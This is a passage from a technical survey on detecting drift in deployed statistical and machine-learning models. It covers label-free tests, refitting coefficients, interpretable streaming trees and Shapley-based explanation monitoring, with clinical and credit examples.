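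If significance tests replace the cut-offs, they can flag changes too small to matter. Du Pisanie and colleagues give an example of 100,000 customers among whom the share of men rises from 50% to 50.5%. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov test gives a p-value of 0.15%, so a bank that followed it would declare its population unstable over a change that almost no practitioner would care about. They suggest measuring the size of a change, for example by the overlap between the two distributions, which is 90% in the three-band example. The overlap is easier to explain than the PSI, but it doesn't measure how much worse the predictions have become.

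### Estimating accuracy without outcomes

Some methods try to estimate accuracy directly from the model's confidence, which is the probability that it gives to its own prediction. A model that puts the risk of an event at 20% is 80% confident that the event will not happen. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance*, proposed Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC), which works as follows:

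1. Measure the model's accuracy on old cases with known outcomes. Say it is 90%.
2. Find the confidence level that 90% of those cases exceed. Say it is 0.62.
3. Count the new cases above 0.62. If 85% of them are, the estimated accuracy is 85%.

ATC requires the old threshold to remain right for the new data, but it does not require the model to be well calibrated. The table compares it with four other methods that Garg et al. tested. The last two columns give the average error of each method's accuracy estimates, in percentage points, on two image tasks. In the first, other people had collected or drawn the new images. In the second, the images showed new subtypes of familiar categories.

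| Method | Estimate of accuracy | Assumption | New image sources | New subtypes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average confidence | Mean confidence on new cases | The model is still calibrated | 6.0 | 29.9 |
| Difference of confidence | Old accuracy minus the fall in mean confidence | Accuracy and confidence fall equally | 5.8 | 29.3 |
| Reweighting | Old accuracy at each confidence level, weighted by how common the level is now | Accuracy at each level is unchanged | 6.5 | 31.5 |
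| Disagreement | Share of new cases on which two separately trained models agree | Calibration still holds | 6.2 | 29.6 |
| ATC | Share of new cases above the old threshold | The threshold still fits | 0.8 | 18.3 |

ATC was the most accurate on both tasks, but an estimate off by 18 points is of little use for deciding whether a model is still safe. All of the benchmarks used images or text, so they are weak evidence about models built on clinical or financial records.

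### Drift that no label-free test can detect

If P(Y|X) changes and P(X) stays the same, none of these methods can work, and neither can any future method that uses the same information. The proof is short. Let f be a frozen model and X₁, …, Xₙ the features of n new cases. A label-free test computes some statistic from the features and the model's outputs:

T = g(X₁, f(X₁), …, Xₙ, f(Xₙ))

Because f is frozen, Xᵢ determines f(Xᵢ), so T depends only on the features. The distribution of T therefore depends only on the distribution of the features, which has not changed. If the test used to raise a false alarm 5% of the time, it will still raise an alarm 5% of the time, however much P(Y|X) has changed and however many cases arrive.

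Adding old data does not help, even with their outcomes, because they contain no information about what happened later. When cases depend on one another over time, the argument holds only if the distribution of the whole sequence, not just of each case, stays the same. The argument assumes nothing about f except that it is frozen, so it applies to a six-variable scorecard as well as a neural network, and to any explanation that software computes from the same inputs and model.

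Suppose the odds of the event double for the 1,000 patients instead of halving. About 143 of them now have the event instead of 80, so the accuracy of predicting "no event" for everyone falls from 92% to 86%. Average confidence still estimates the accuracy at 92%, and the PSI of the scores is still zero apart from sampling noise. Adding a million patients without outcomes would change neither result, but outcomes for a few hundred patients would be enough to detect the change. When the odds halve, as in the original example, the model predicts 40 events among 500 patients and about 22 occur, about three standard deviations too few.

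Drift that affects only P(Y|X) may be rare in practice, since whatever changes the outcomes often changes some input too. But a change in the inputs doesn't reveal what happened to the outcomes. Suppose half of all patients have a disease, and a test is positive for 80% of those who have it and 20% of those who don't. Half of the results are positive, and a positive result means an 80% risk. Later, only 32% are positive. Under covariate shift, a positive result still means an 80% risk, and 39% of patients have the disease. Under label shift, the share π with the disease satisfies

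0.8π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.32

so π is 20% and a positive result means only a 50% risk. The inputs are identical in the two cases. Garg and colleagues prove the corresponding result for accuracy: no single method can estimate it correctly under both kinds of shift.

An analyst who has good reason to believe that label shift has occurred can use this equation to correct the predictions. Black box shift estimation is based on this idea, and *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* (2025) describes it as a way to adjust a model using unlabelled data and a table of its past errors. The reason for believing in label shift has to come from outside the data, for example from knowing that an epidemic has ended while the symptoms of the disease have stayed the same. Records that the model doesn't use can also help. For example, a hospital's prescriptions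 will probably show that it has introduced a better treatment.

### Alarms for shifts that do no harm

Label-free tests also raise alarms when predictions have not got worse. Panda, Srinivas and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Model Drift Detection*, point out that unusual new cases may lie far from the boundary between two predicted classes, on the correct side. If a lender starts to attract very rich applicants, its mix of applicants changes, but its model may classify nearly all of the new ones correctly.

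*When to Trust a PFN* (2026) reports this problem in tabular foundation models, which are large networks pretrained to make predictions from many different tables. The paper found it in four real datasets, including ones on hospital readmission in diabetes and on credit default. Five standard shift detectors separated the new data from the old with an AUC of at least 0.9 on every dataset, yet accuracy fell by less than the paper's threshold for harm. CALD, the paper's main detector, also raised alarms on all four datasets with at least one of the two models tested. The threshold was 4.84 percentage points, based on what a sample of 1,280 cases could establish. A hospital might well object to a loss of four points, and calibration can fail even when accuracy doesn't drop, so some of these alarms may have been more useful than the paper's classification implies.

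Even a justified drift alarm doesn't show what caused the change. du Pisanie and colleagues imagine a scorecard that penalises recent credit enquiries. A new lender checks the whole population for marketing, so everybody gains an enquiry without becoming riskier. They describe this as a change with no real effect on the model's accuracy, but the scorecard would overestimate the risk of anyone whom the extra enquiry pushed over its limit. The right response is to discount the marketing enquiries, but discounting the extra enquiries would be a mistake if people had really begun to apply for more credit.

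Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues (2026), in *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift*, try to separate changes in the population from faults in the software that prepares the features. They reproduce both on old cases with known outcomes, and use the results to estimate the model's current performance and how much a repair would improve it. In experiments on real datasets, separating the two causes generally improved both estimates. However, the faults were simulated, and the method must assume that the old relation between features and outcome still holds once it has accounted for both causes.

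The 2015 switch from ICD-9 to ICD-10 codes gives researchers a real change with a known date. In *Unsupervised Characterization of Temporal Dataset Shifts as an Early Indicator*, Fernández-Narro, Ferri and colleagues (2025) analysed 239,246 admissions to a Boston hospital from 2008 to 2019, of which 2.9% ended in death. They first grouped the old and new codes into shared chapters, such as diseases of the circulatory system. Without using the outcomes, they then estimated each year's feature distribution and grouped similar years. This produced two clusters, 2008–2014 and 2015–2019.

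Separately, they fitted random forests and boosted trees to each year's records and tested every model on all 12 years. Models generally did best on years from the same coding era as their training data. When they grouped the years by the share of deaths that the random forests correctly predicted, the break fell between 2013 and 2014, one year before the break in the features. Fisher's exact test for an association between the two groupings gave a p-value of 0.02.

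That p-value overstates the evidence. The test treats the 12 years as independent, but neighbouring years resemble each other, so each grouping amounts to a single break in time. Two breaks placed at random among the 11 gaps between years would fall in the same gap or in adjacent ones about a quarter of the time. The anonymised dates could also be off by a year, although the main conclusions held when the researchers used three-year periods instead.

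The coding change is still the most plausible explanation for both breaks, particularly since the neural network for heart failure and stroke described earlier also lost accuracy in late 2015. It is unclear whether the features could have given an early warning, because Fernández-Narro and colleagues analysed complete records retrospectively, and hospitals usually assign diagnosis codes at discharge, when they already know whether the patient survived. To look for concept drift, they used the deaths, which the proof above shows is necessary.

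Newer monitoring methods are designed to raise an alarm only when performance falls. *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025) proposes D3M, which tracks disagreement between models instead of testing for any change in the inputs. Models that fit the old data equally well tend to disagree about new cases where the old data do not determine the answer, and errors are most likely in these cases. D3M is guaranteed to detect deterioration only under assumptions about how the data change. Disagreement between frozen models depends only on the inputs, so it cannot reveal a change in P(Y|X) alone.

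*Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (2026) defines a harmful shift as one that raises the model's average loss too far above its level under normal conditions. Prediction-powered methods combine a few true outcomes with many predicted ones and use the true outcomes to correct errors in the predictions, so they require fewer labels but still require some.

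An organisation can also choose which outcomes to collect. Rabanser and his co-authors suggest starting with the cases that a classifier test most confidently identifies as new, and checking whether the model is right about them. This is an efficient way to find out whether a shift in the inputs is harmful, but it can't find concept drift that leaves the inputs unchanged, because no case then looks newer than any other. *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* recommends sampling from every important demographic and clinical group to estimate the outcome rate. It notes that detecting a change in this rate takes fewer labels than detecting concept drift, which requires each case's features as well as its outcome.

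## Finding drift by comparing the parameters of transparent models

A readable model might make drift easier to detect in two ways. Without needing new outcomes, an analyst can read the deployed model to learn which relations it depends on, and then watch for events that would break them. Once the outcomes of recent cases are known, the analyst can also fit the same kind of model to those cases and compare its parameters with those of the deployed model.

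### What a frozen model reveals

In the mid-1990s a large research project compared methods of predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit those at high risk and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate, with an AUC of 0.86 on one dataset against 0.77 for logistic regression. But a less accurate system that produced readable rules had learned that patients with asthma were less likely to die of pneumonia than other patients. The pattern was real, because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with a history of asthma straight to intensive care, where treatment brought their risk below average.

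The researchers knew several ways to repair the asthma error in the neural networks, but they couldn't tell what similar errors the networks contained, so they chose logistic regression instead. That model had learned the same pattern, but they could correct it by changing one weight.

The asthma term is accurate only while asthmatic patients keep getting intensive care. Suppose that 6% of them die with immediate intensive care and 15% without it. A model fitted while they all received it predicts 6%. If the hospital runs short of intensive-care beds, or starts sending these patients home because the model rates them as low risk, the true risk rises to at least 15% but the prediction stays at 6%. For a model with no feature for treatment, this is concept drift. The patients' recorded features are the same as before, so tests on inputs and scores will not detect the change. Someone who has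 read the asthma term and knows the reason for it can instead monitor the share of asthmatic patients who go to intensive care, which the hospital can measure long before it has seen enough deaths to check the model.

Caruana and colleagues later fitted an additive model, with some terms for pairs of features, to 14,199 patients from one of the project's datasets. Its AUC was 0.857, compared with 0.846 for a random forest and 0.843 for logistic regression. The model again gave asthmatics a lower risk. It did the same for patients with chronic lung disease or a history of chest pain, and the researchers suspected that earlier or more aggressive care explained these results too. The plot for heart rate also led them to discover that the recorded rate was 0 for 91% of patients and between 40 and 120 for none, apparently because the database stored normal values as 0. If new equipment began to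 store the actual readings, most patients would move into a range where the model had no data.

Someone reading a model's terms can only catch errors that look wrong. The asthma term stood out because it contradicted medical knowledge. The model also gives cancer patients a higher risk, which few doctors would question, although that term too depends on how hospitals treated cancer at the time. Large models are harder to check. For a second model, which predicted hospital readmission with more than 4,000 terms, Caruana and colleagues examined only the six largest terms for each of three patients. The readable model may be different from the deployed one, since the rule that made the researchers distrust the neural networks came from a separate system.

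To detect drift from a model's parameters, an analyst has to estimate them again on newer data, because a frozen model's coefficients don't change. If a hospital stops sending asthmatic patients to intensive care in March, the frozen model's asthma coefficient will be the same in April as it was in February.

### Comparing an old fit with a new one

Because refitting requires outcomes, it can't begin any earlier than a direct check of calibration. What it might add is information about which relation has changed. For a logistic regression fitted separately to two periods, the usual test for one coefficient is

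z = (b_old − b_new) / √(SE_old² + SE_new²)

where SE is the standard error, the typical size of the sampling error in the estimate. Suppose the coefficient for emergency admission was 0.80 in the development data, with a standard error of 0.10, and is 0.45 in last year's data, with a standard error of 0.12. An emergency used to multiply the odds of death by 2.23 and now multiplies them by 1.57. The test gives

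z = 0.35 / √(0.0100 + 0.0144) = 2.24

If the analyst had tested only this coefficient, the change would count as evidence of drift, because z exceeds 1.96, the threshold at the usual 5% level. But if the model has 20 coefficients and the analyst tests them all, the Bonferroni correction raises the threshold to 3.02, and z does not exceed it.

The coefficient may still have changed. If its true value had fallen by 0.35, the corrected test would detect the fall only about 22% of the time. Because the development data are fixed, bringing this difference up to the threshold would take more than four times as many new cases. An analyst with one year of recent data would have to wait more than three years for them. A calibration check pools the evidence from every case, so in the earlier example of 1,000 patients, outcomes for a few hundred were enough to detect that the odds of the event had halved.

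Reading the frozen model first makes the comparison more powerful. An analyst who already suspects one coefficient, as a reader of the pneumonia model would suspect the one for asthma, can test it alone against the threshold of 1.96. This test has about a 61% chance of detecting the same fall. The correction is still necessary if the analyst chooses the coefficient after looking at the new estimates.

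Additive models need more care, because their parameters are curves. Caruana and colleagues shift each curve so that its average contribution across the training patients is zero. Suppose age adds nothing to the log-odds of patients under 65 and 0.4 to those of older patients. If half the patients are older, the curve takes the values −0.20 and +0.20. Refitting the model when 80% of patients are older gives −0.32 and +0.08, and the intercept rises by 0.12. Both values have dropped, but every prediction is the same. The analyst should compare the gap between the two age groups, which is still 0.4.

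The details of a curve can also come from noise. In the pneumonia model, risk jumps at about age 67 and again at 86, then drops above 100. Caruana and colleagues think the first jump may be real, perhaps because people retire and their insurance changes, but they attribute the drop to the small number of very old patients. If the drop disappeared from a later fit, it would most likely have been noise in the earlier one.

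### Parameters that change without drift

As the earlier example of blood pressure readings from two arms showed, correlated predictors can trade weight while the predictions barely change. In a linear regression with two predictors whose correlation is r, the standard error of each coefficient is larger than it would be without the correlation by a factor of

1 / √(1 − r²)

When two predictors have a correlation of 0.95, the standard errors of their coefficients are 3.2 times as large as they would be if the predictors were uncorrelated. An ordinary significance test allows for this, so its main fault is missing real changes. Someone who compares the coefficients by eye, without their standard errors, may mistake a shift of weight between the predictors for drift. Running the old and new models on the same cases helps guard against this mistake. If their predictions agree, the change in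 the coefficients has had no practical effect on those cases.

Caruana and colleagues warn that adding or removing features and retraining the model can change the curves for the remaining features, because those features are correlated with the ones added or removed. A refit that also drops an obsolete diagnosis code therefore mixes the effects of drift with those of changing the feature set.

Trees and rule lists vary even more, because a slightly different sample can lead the fitting procedure to choose a different feature. Guidotti and Ruggieri (2018), in *Assessing the Stability of Interpretable Models*, measured this on ten public datasets. They fitted decision trees, sets of rules and linear models 50 times to overlapping samples of each dataset, and calculated how similar the selected features were in each pair of fits. Linear models selected the most consistent features and trees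 the least consistent, but the ranking by accuracy was roughly the reverse, with trees and rules ahead of linear models. They also tried several ways of selecting features and rebalancing the classes before fitting. Selecting features first made the results more consistent, while rebalancing produced more fits that differed sharply from the rest.

The advantage of linear models is partly an artefact, because a linear model that gives every feature some weight always "selects" the same features, even if the weights change a great deal. Their poor accuracy may also be partly due to coding the classes as integers, which is a poor fit for the three datasets with 6, 7 and 19 classes. The result for trees is harder to dismiss, because the trees differed even though any two training samples shared about nine-tenths of their cases and nothing had drifted between them. Two successive years of records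 normally share no cases, so an analyst should expect trees trained on them to differ more than this, even without drift.

Guidotti and Ruggieri also cite earlier work showing that when features are redundant, models can select different ones and still make much the same predictions. Several readable models may therefore fit the data equally well but support different explanations of it. If last year's tree splits first on income and this year's on existing debt, debt may have become more important, or the two splits may have been almost equally good in both years.

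To tell drift from chance variation, an analyst needs to know how much the model varies without drift. One way to estimate this is to pool the cases from both periods, divide them at random into two groups of the original sizes, fit a model to each group and measure the difference between the models. The analyst repeats this many times and checks whether the difference between the real periods is unusually large. If it is, the data have changed over time, but the change could be only in the mix of cases, because a tree can choose different splits when P(X) changes and P(Y|X) does not.

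### Level and structural drift in Silesian intensive care

Refitting a logistic regression should in principle separate level drift, which changes only β₀, from structural drift, which changes the other coefficients relative to one another. In *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026) refitted such a model using 25,344 admissions to 34 intensive-care units in and around Silesia, in southern Poland, between 2010 and 2020. The registry kept the same variable definitions throughout. Death in the unit occurred in 43.4% of the admissions.

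They divided the admissions into five consecutive periods of equal size and tested whether each characteristic's association with death differed between them. To correct for multiple tests, they used the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, which limits the expected share of false positives among the results it flags and is less strict than Bonferroni. Tested individually, 22 of 48 characteristics had associations that differed between periods. In a logistic regression that adjusted for the other characteristics, 15 of 37 did.

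Some of these changes were large. Circulatory failure on admission multiplied the odds of death by 2.99 in the first period and by 4.80 in the last. The odds ratio for high blood pressure rose from 0.85, which would suggest protection, to 1.12. Liberski and colleagues consider it implausible that the biological effect of high blood pressure reversed in a decade. Over the same years the share of patients with the diagnosis rose from 37.5% to 61.1%, so it probably came to describe a less select group. The odds ratio for cancer fell from 0.96 to 0.46, but by then a regional cancer unit was supplying more of the patients. That change was no longer significant after adjustment for the unit that treated each patient. Only six characteristics changed significantly both after that adjustment and after adjustment for the other characteristics.

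The choice of periods also affects what an analyst sees. Of the 22 associations that changed, 21 rose and fell instead of moving steadily in one direction. The odds ratios for infection across the five periods were 1.14, 1.28, 1.35, 1.75 and 1.26. An analyst comparing only the first and last periods would see little change, while one comparing the first and fourth would see a strong trend. The way outcomes are recorded also affects the results. When the researchers left out 921 admissions with an unclear outcome code, under 4% of the total, their conclusion changed for 10 of the 48 characteristics.

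These shifts did little harm to predictions. The researchers fitted the adjusted model to the first period and tested it on the second, then repeated this for each later period, fitting the model to all the earlier ones. The AUC on unseen periods ranged from 0.752 to 0.795, and the calibration slope from 0.99 to 1.19. Even a slope of 1.19 is a modest error, since with an intercept of 0 it would change a prediction of 80% to 84%. The clearest error was in the level of risk, which the model overestimated in the last period. It predicted that 44.4% of patients would die, but 40.5% did, and the calibration intercept was −0.204. Liberski and colleagues conclude that the model had undergone level drift, and that the changes in its individual weights had partly cancelled out.

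That is a reasonable interpretation of the overall predictions, but a slope near 1 doesn't prove that the weights haven't changed. Suppose a model gives two independent, equally variable predictors a weight of 1 each, and their true weights become 1.5 and 0.5. The model now gives the first predictor too little weight and the second too much. These errors largely cancel in the calibration slope, which stays above 0.9 even though one true weight is now three times the other. Patients with a high value on only one predictor would get inaccurate risk estimates, as men and women did in the earlier example of errors that cancel across subgroups.

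The study also didn't test how well a model performs over ten years without retraining. Each version was trained on every period before the one it was tested on, so the model for 2016 to 2020 had data up to late 2016. A model frozen in 2012 might have done worse. The results therefore support checking the intercept regularly more strongly than they support leaving the weights unchanged for a decade.

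Liberski and colleagues suggest that hospitals monitor individual coefficients as well as calibration to detect drift as it happens. But in their results, an alarm on every significant coefficient would have sounded for 15 of 37 characteristics, when correcting the measured loss of accuracy mainly required lowering the intercept. Monitoring coefficients makes more sense for finding the cause of a calibration failure. It also makes sense for researchers studying the effect of one characteristic, because a single odds ratio estimated from all ten years would have averaged over periods in which the association differed.

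### Models designed to be read as they change

Some models update themselves with each new batch of cases, so they don't need separate refits. The best-known readable one is the Hoeffding tree, which splits a branch only after enough cases have arrived that the chosen split is very likely the best available. The basic version never revises a split, so it keeps growing and eventually becomes hard to read. *Advances on Concept Drift Detection in Regression Tasks using Social Networks Theory* (2023) describes two early alternatives. FIMT-DD is a tree with a linear model in each leaf, and it revises its branches when it detects drift. AMRules keeps a set of rules and prunes them when the Page–Hinkley test, which adds up deviations from a running average, signals a change.

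Haug, Broelemann and Kasneci (2022), in *Dynamic Model Tree for Interpretable Data Stream Learning*, argue that a model of this kind is interpretable only if people can understand its changes as well as its current form. Their Dynamic Model Tree keeps a small logistic regression at every node and updates it as outcomes arrive. It decides whether to split a leaf by comparing losses, where the loss is the negative log-likelihood, a measure of how badly the predicted probabilities fit the outcomes:

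gain = loss of one regression for the leaf − combined loss of two regressions after the split

The tree splits if doing so reduces the loss by at least k − ln ε, where k is the number of parameters in each regression and a smaller ε raises the threshold. With nine parameters and an ε of 0.001, the threshold is 15.9. The tree also checks its existing branches and replaces a branch with a single regression if that would fit well enough. It needs no separate drift detector, and every split or removal corresponds to a measured change in how well the model fits some group of cases.

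Haug and colleagues compared it with other trees on 13 data streams, ten real and three simulated. The table gives averages across the streams. The F1 score combines the share of flagged cases that are correct with the share of true cases that are flagged, and higher is better.

| Model | F1 score | Splits | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dynamic Model Tree | 0.78 | 17.7 | 290 |
| FIMT-DD | 0.74 | 22.2 | 337 |
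| Basic Hoeffding tree | 0.70 | 188.5 | 378 |
| Hoeffding tree with naive Bayes leaves | 0.77 | 678.8 | 14,731 |
| Adaptive Hoeffding tree | 0.69 | 47.6 | 103 |
| Extremely Fast Decision Tree | 0.73 | 27.0 | 55 |

The Dynamic Model Tree had the best average accuracy and the fewest splits, and it came first or second on all six streams with known drift. On a stream of chemical-sensor readings, however, its F1 score was 0.29, compared with 0.55 for the Extremely Fast Decision Tree. Haug and colleagues caution that tests of statistical significance are uncommon for such streams, and they had to write their own version of FIMT-DD. Whether the Dynamic Model Tree is the easiest to read depends on whether one counts splits or parameters. It has few splits because each leaf contains a whole regression, and two of its rivals had far fewer parameters. The researchers counted both but did not ask anyone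 to read the trees or explain their changes.

In *Robust Stream Classification using Time Neutralising Decision Trees*, Gower-Winter and Krempl (2026) object that most detectors report when drift occurred but not which cases it affected. Their method stores old cases and builds a new tree from them, with arrival time as an extra feature during training. If time separates the outcomes at a node better than any ordinary feature by a set margin, the method divides that node's cases into periods. It compares the outcomes in each earlier period with those in the latest one, sets aside the periods that differ significantly and continues with the rest. A fraud model could thus set aside old records of foreign payments while keeping old records of domestic ones, and reuse the foreign records if the earlier pattern returned.

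Gower-Winter and Krempl tested the method on 24 real and partly real streams and report strong evidence of best-in-class performance. It has two weaknesses as a way of finding drift. The method keeps an old period unless the test finds a significant difference, so a short period with few cases can stay in the training data even if its outcomes followed a different pattern. Because the tree uses time only during training, the finished tree doesn't show which old cases the method discarded. An analyst who wants to know where drift occurred would need the software to record them.

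## Monitoring opaque models through their explanations

An analyst can monitor a model that has no coefficients to compare over time, such as a random forest, by tracking post hoc explanations of its predictions. Most methods use Shapley attributions, which give each feature a share of an individual prediction. How well these explanations compensate for the model's opacity depends on how accurately they describe the model and what they reveal that its inputs, predictions and errors don't.

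### How Shapley attributions work

The Shapley value comes from game theory, where it divides a team's winnings among its players. Here the players are the features, and the winnings are the difference between the prediction for one case, f(x), and the average prediction. For any set T of features, let v(T) be the change in the expected prediction when an analyst learns only the values of those features:

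v(T) = E[f(X) | X_T = x_T] − E[f(X)]

The effect of adding feature j depends on which features the analyst already knows. The Shapley attribution therefore averages that effect over every order in which the p features could be revealed:

φⱼ = Σ [ |T|! (p − |T| − 1)! / p! ] × [ v(T ∪ {j}) − v(T) ]

The sum runs over every set T that does not contain j. The attributions for a case add up to its prediction minus the average prediction.

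Suppose a fraud model has two features, whether a card payment is foreign and whether it happens at night. Each is true for half of all payments, independently of the other. The model predicts a 9% risk for foreign payments at night and 1% for all others, so the average prediction is 3%. For a foreign payment at night, learning first that it is foreign raises the expected risk from 3% to 5%, a gain of 2 points. If we already know that it happened at night, learning that it is foreign raises the risk from 5% to 9%, a gain of 4 points. The attribution to "foreign" is the average of these two gains, 3 points. The table gives all the attributions in percentage points.

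| Payment | Predicted risk | Attribution to country | Attribution to hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foreign, night | 9% | +3 | +3 |
| Foreign, day | 1% | +1 | −3 |
| Domestic, night | 1% | −3 | +1 |
| Domestic, day | 1% | −1 | −1 |

When features are correlated, the attributions also depend on how the software fills in the features not yet known. Conditional attributions use values that occur together with the known ones, as in the formula for v(T). Interventional attributions draw the unknown values independently of the known ones. Suppose a model uses only the country of a payment, and a currency field always matches the country. Conditional attributions give currency half the credit because learning the currency reveals the country, while interventional attributions give it none because changing the currency never changes the prediction. Unless this choice and the background data that define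 the average stay fixed, attributions can change over time for reasons unrelated to drift.

### Attributions in a linear model

For a linear model with independent features, f(x) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + … + βₚxₚ, learning the value of feature j replaces its mean μⱼ with xⱼ. This changes the expected prediction by the same amount whatever else the analyst already knows, so the average over all orders is simply

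φⱼ = βⱼ(xⱼ − μⱼ)

Mougan, Broelemann and colleagues (2023), in *Explanation Shift*, use the same formula. For a logistic regression it applies to the log-odds.

Now suppose an analyst runs the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test on each feature's attributions. If βⱼ is positive, an attribution is at or below some level t exactly when

xⱼ ≤ μⱼ + t/βⱼ

The share of attributions below any level therefore equals the share of inputs below a corresponding level, so the largest gap between the shares in the old and new data is the same for both. A negative coefficient reverses the order of the values but does not change the largest gap. A coefficient of zero makes every attribution zero, so drift in an unused feature can never trigger an alarm. In T-MACS, the chest-pain model, the troponin attribution is 0.089 times the difference between a patient's troponin and the average. Testing this attribution gives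 the same result as testing troponin.

For a scorecard, this test only adds a list of features to ignore, which a reader can already make from the scorecard. The average attribution is a little more useful because it weights each change by its effect on the predictions. For example, if average troponin rises by 10 units, the average log-odds rise by 0.89. But a reader can also calculate this by multiplying the change in troponin by its published coefficient.

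Mougan and colleagues give a linear example in which two features become correlated while their separate distributions stay the same, and they state that the attributions to each feature change. By the formula above, the attributions stay the same if the analyst keeps the original background, and change only if the analyst recalculates conditional attributions using the new correlation.

### What interactions add

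In the fraud model, the attribution to a foreign payment depends on the hour. Suppose all foreign payments now happen at night and all domestic ones during the day. Half of payments are still foreign and half still happen at night, so testing either feature alone shows no change. But the attributions to country, which used to be +3, +1, −1 and −3 in equal proportions, are now only +3 and −1. The Kolmogorov-Smirnov statistic is 0 for both inputs and 0.25 for both sets of attributions.

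Mougan and colleagues demonstrated the same effect with boosted trees. They simulated an outcome equal to the product of two features plus noise, then raised the correlation between the features from 0 to 0.2. With 50,000 cases before and after the change, tests on the two inputs gave p-values of 0.33 and 0.60, while tests on the attributions gave p-values below 10⁻¹⁴⁷. When they instead shifted a third feature that did not affect the outcome, the test on that input detected the shift but the test on the attributions did not.

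Tests on one input at a time, however, are a weak baseline for judging a test on attributions. In the fraud example, a classifier trained to tell old payments from new would detect that two of the four combinations had disappeared, and the average prediction would rise from 3% to 5%. Attributions add a focus on the combinations that affect the model's output. They can also reveal changes that cancel out in the predictions. In another of the simulations, one feature rose by 1 and the other fell by 1, so their sum had the same distribution as before, but both sets of attributions changed. It is less clear whether an operator should want an alarm about such a change, because the predictions may be as accurate as before.

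The proposed monitor is a classifier test that trains a second model to tell old cases from new ones using attributions instead of raw features. The second model's coefficients suggest which features changed. In simulations with three features, this detector responded more strongly to a growing correlation than detectors that used the inputs or predictions, and it correctly gave almost no weight to the feature that had not changed. Part of the advantage may come from using logistic regression as the second model. Logistic regression on raw inputs cannot detect a change in correlation that leaves every feature's average the same, but the boosted trees have already converted that change into a change in the attributions.

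They also tried the detector on American census data. They trained boosted trees on Californian records from 2014 to predict whether people commute for more than 20 minutes, then compared these records with 2018 data from each state and Puerto Rico. California in 2018 looked most like the original data and Puerto Rico least. For Puerto Rico, the feature that contributed most was citizenship status. That is sensible, but the census has a separate citizenship code for people born in Puerto Rico and other US territories, so a test on the raw inputs would have found the same feature. They also did not measure whether predictions were less accurate when attributions shifted more.

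Like other label-free tests, this one cannot detect a change in P(Y|X) alone, and Mougan and colleagues acknowledge this.

### Explaining a shift in the average prediction

When a bank sees its average predicted risk shift, it will want to know why. In *SHAPSHIFT*, Bewley, Amoukou and colleagues at JPMorgan (2026) divide such a shift among changes in the make-up of the population. They start from the fact that a decision tree's average prediction depends only on the share of cases that takes each branch.

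The fraud model can be written as a tree that splits first on country and then, for foreign payments, on the hour. Its average prediction, in percent, is

1 + 8 × (share foreign) × (share of foreign payments at night)

Suppose the share of payments that are foreign rises from 50% to 60%, and the share of foreign payments that happen at night rises from 50% to 75%. The average prediction rises from 3% to 4.6%. The rise in foreign payments adds 0.4 percentage points if it is applied first and 0.6 if it is applied second, so its Shapley value is the average, 0.5. The shift toward night accounts for the other 1.1 points. The average prediction therefore rose mainly because a larger share of foreign payments happened at night.

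For a random forest, the method analyses each tree and keeps the one that leaves the least of the change unexplained. For a neural network, it grows a surrogate tree. Bewley and colleagues tested the method on 250 differences between state-year pairs in census data, using eight-leaf trees as explanations. For every type of model, less than 6% of the change in the mean prediction remained unexplained on average.

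They also checked whether the attributions matched the effect of reweighting the data to reproduce each change in the population. The median correlation was above 0.998. For neural networks, they compared the method with two adapted from optimal transport, which pairs each old case with a similar new one. These had median correlations of 0.875 and 0.755 and took about ten times as long. The three correlations aren't strictly comparable, because the check on the optimal transport methods moved cases to new feature values instead of reweighting them.

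In one example, a random forest's predicted rate of malignancy in breast samples fell by 25.3 percentage points. The best of its 100 trees left 0.4% of the fall unexplained, and the worst left 31.2%. The best tree attributed most of the fall to a single cell measurement, but because trees are unstable, as described earlier, another that explained nearly as much might have split on a different, correlated measurement. The method also does not test whether a change is larger than chance would produce. It explains only the predictions, so the fall could mean that fewer samples were malignant or that the forest had begun to miss malignant ones.

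### Tracing errors to features once outcomes arrive

With outcomes, an analyst can attribute the model's errors instead of its predictions. Suppose the fraud rate among foreign payments at night falls from 9% to 1%, the same as for other payments, and nothing else changes. The inputs, predictions and ordinary attributions are exactly as before. But consider what the hour contributes to accuracy. If software hides the hour and treats every payment as a daytime one, the model predicts 1% for everyone. Restoring the hour reduces the average squared error by

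¼ × (0.16q − 0.008)

where q is the true fraud rate among foreign payments at night. At 9% the reduction is 0.0016. At 1% it is −0.0016, so the hour now makes predictions worse by as much as it used to improve them.

Mougan and colleagues credit Lundberg and colleagues (2020) with the first use of explanations to detect changes in a model. The 2020 paper, *From Local Explanations to Global Understanding with Explainable AI for Trees*, calculates Shapley values for the loss on each case, so that each feature receives a share of the error. To illustrate this with a hospital model that predicts how long procedures will take, Lundberg and colleagues swapped the labels of two operating rooms partway through the records. The swap was obvious in the share of the error attributed to one of the rooms, though not visible in the overall error. The same kind of plot also revealed a brief, previously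 unnoticed corruption of the field for general anaesthesia. But the researchers knew which field to inspect, and an operator who watches hundreds of such plots will see some of them jump by chance.

Permutation importance takes less computation. It shuffles one feature among the cases and measures how much the loss increases. *Agnostic Explanation of Model Change based on Feature Importance* (Muschalik, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2022) adapts it to models that update as cases arrive, reports an explanation only when feature importance has changed enough, and tests the method on simulated streams. *datadriftR* (Dar and Cavus, 2024) proposes Profile Drift Detection, which compares partial dependence profiles. Such a profile shows how a model's average prediction varies with one feature, much like a curve in an additive model. A frozen model's profile can change only if its background cases do,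 so the method has to fit a model to recent outcomes to reveal concept drift. The comparison then has the same weakness as comparing refitted coefficients or trees.

TRIPODD, the method that Panda and colleagues propose, avoids refitting by testing the frozen model directly. It works as follows:

1. Choose a feature and a set of other features. Replace every feature outside the set with zero and measure the model's average loss.
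2. Restore the chosen feature and record how much the loss falls.
3. Do this for old and new cases, and take the difference between the two reductions.
4. Repeat for other sets, keep the largest difference, and multiply it by the number of cases in each window.
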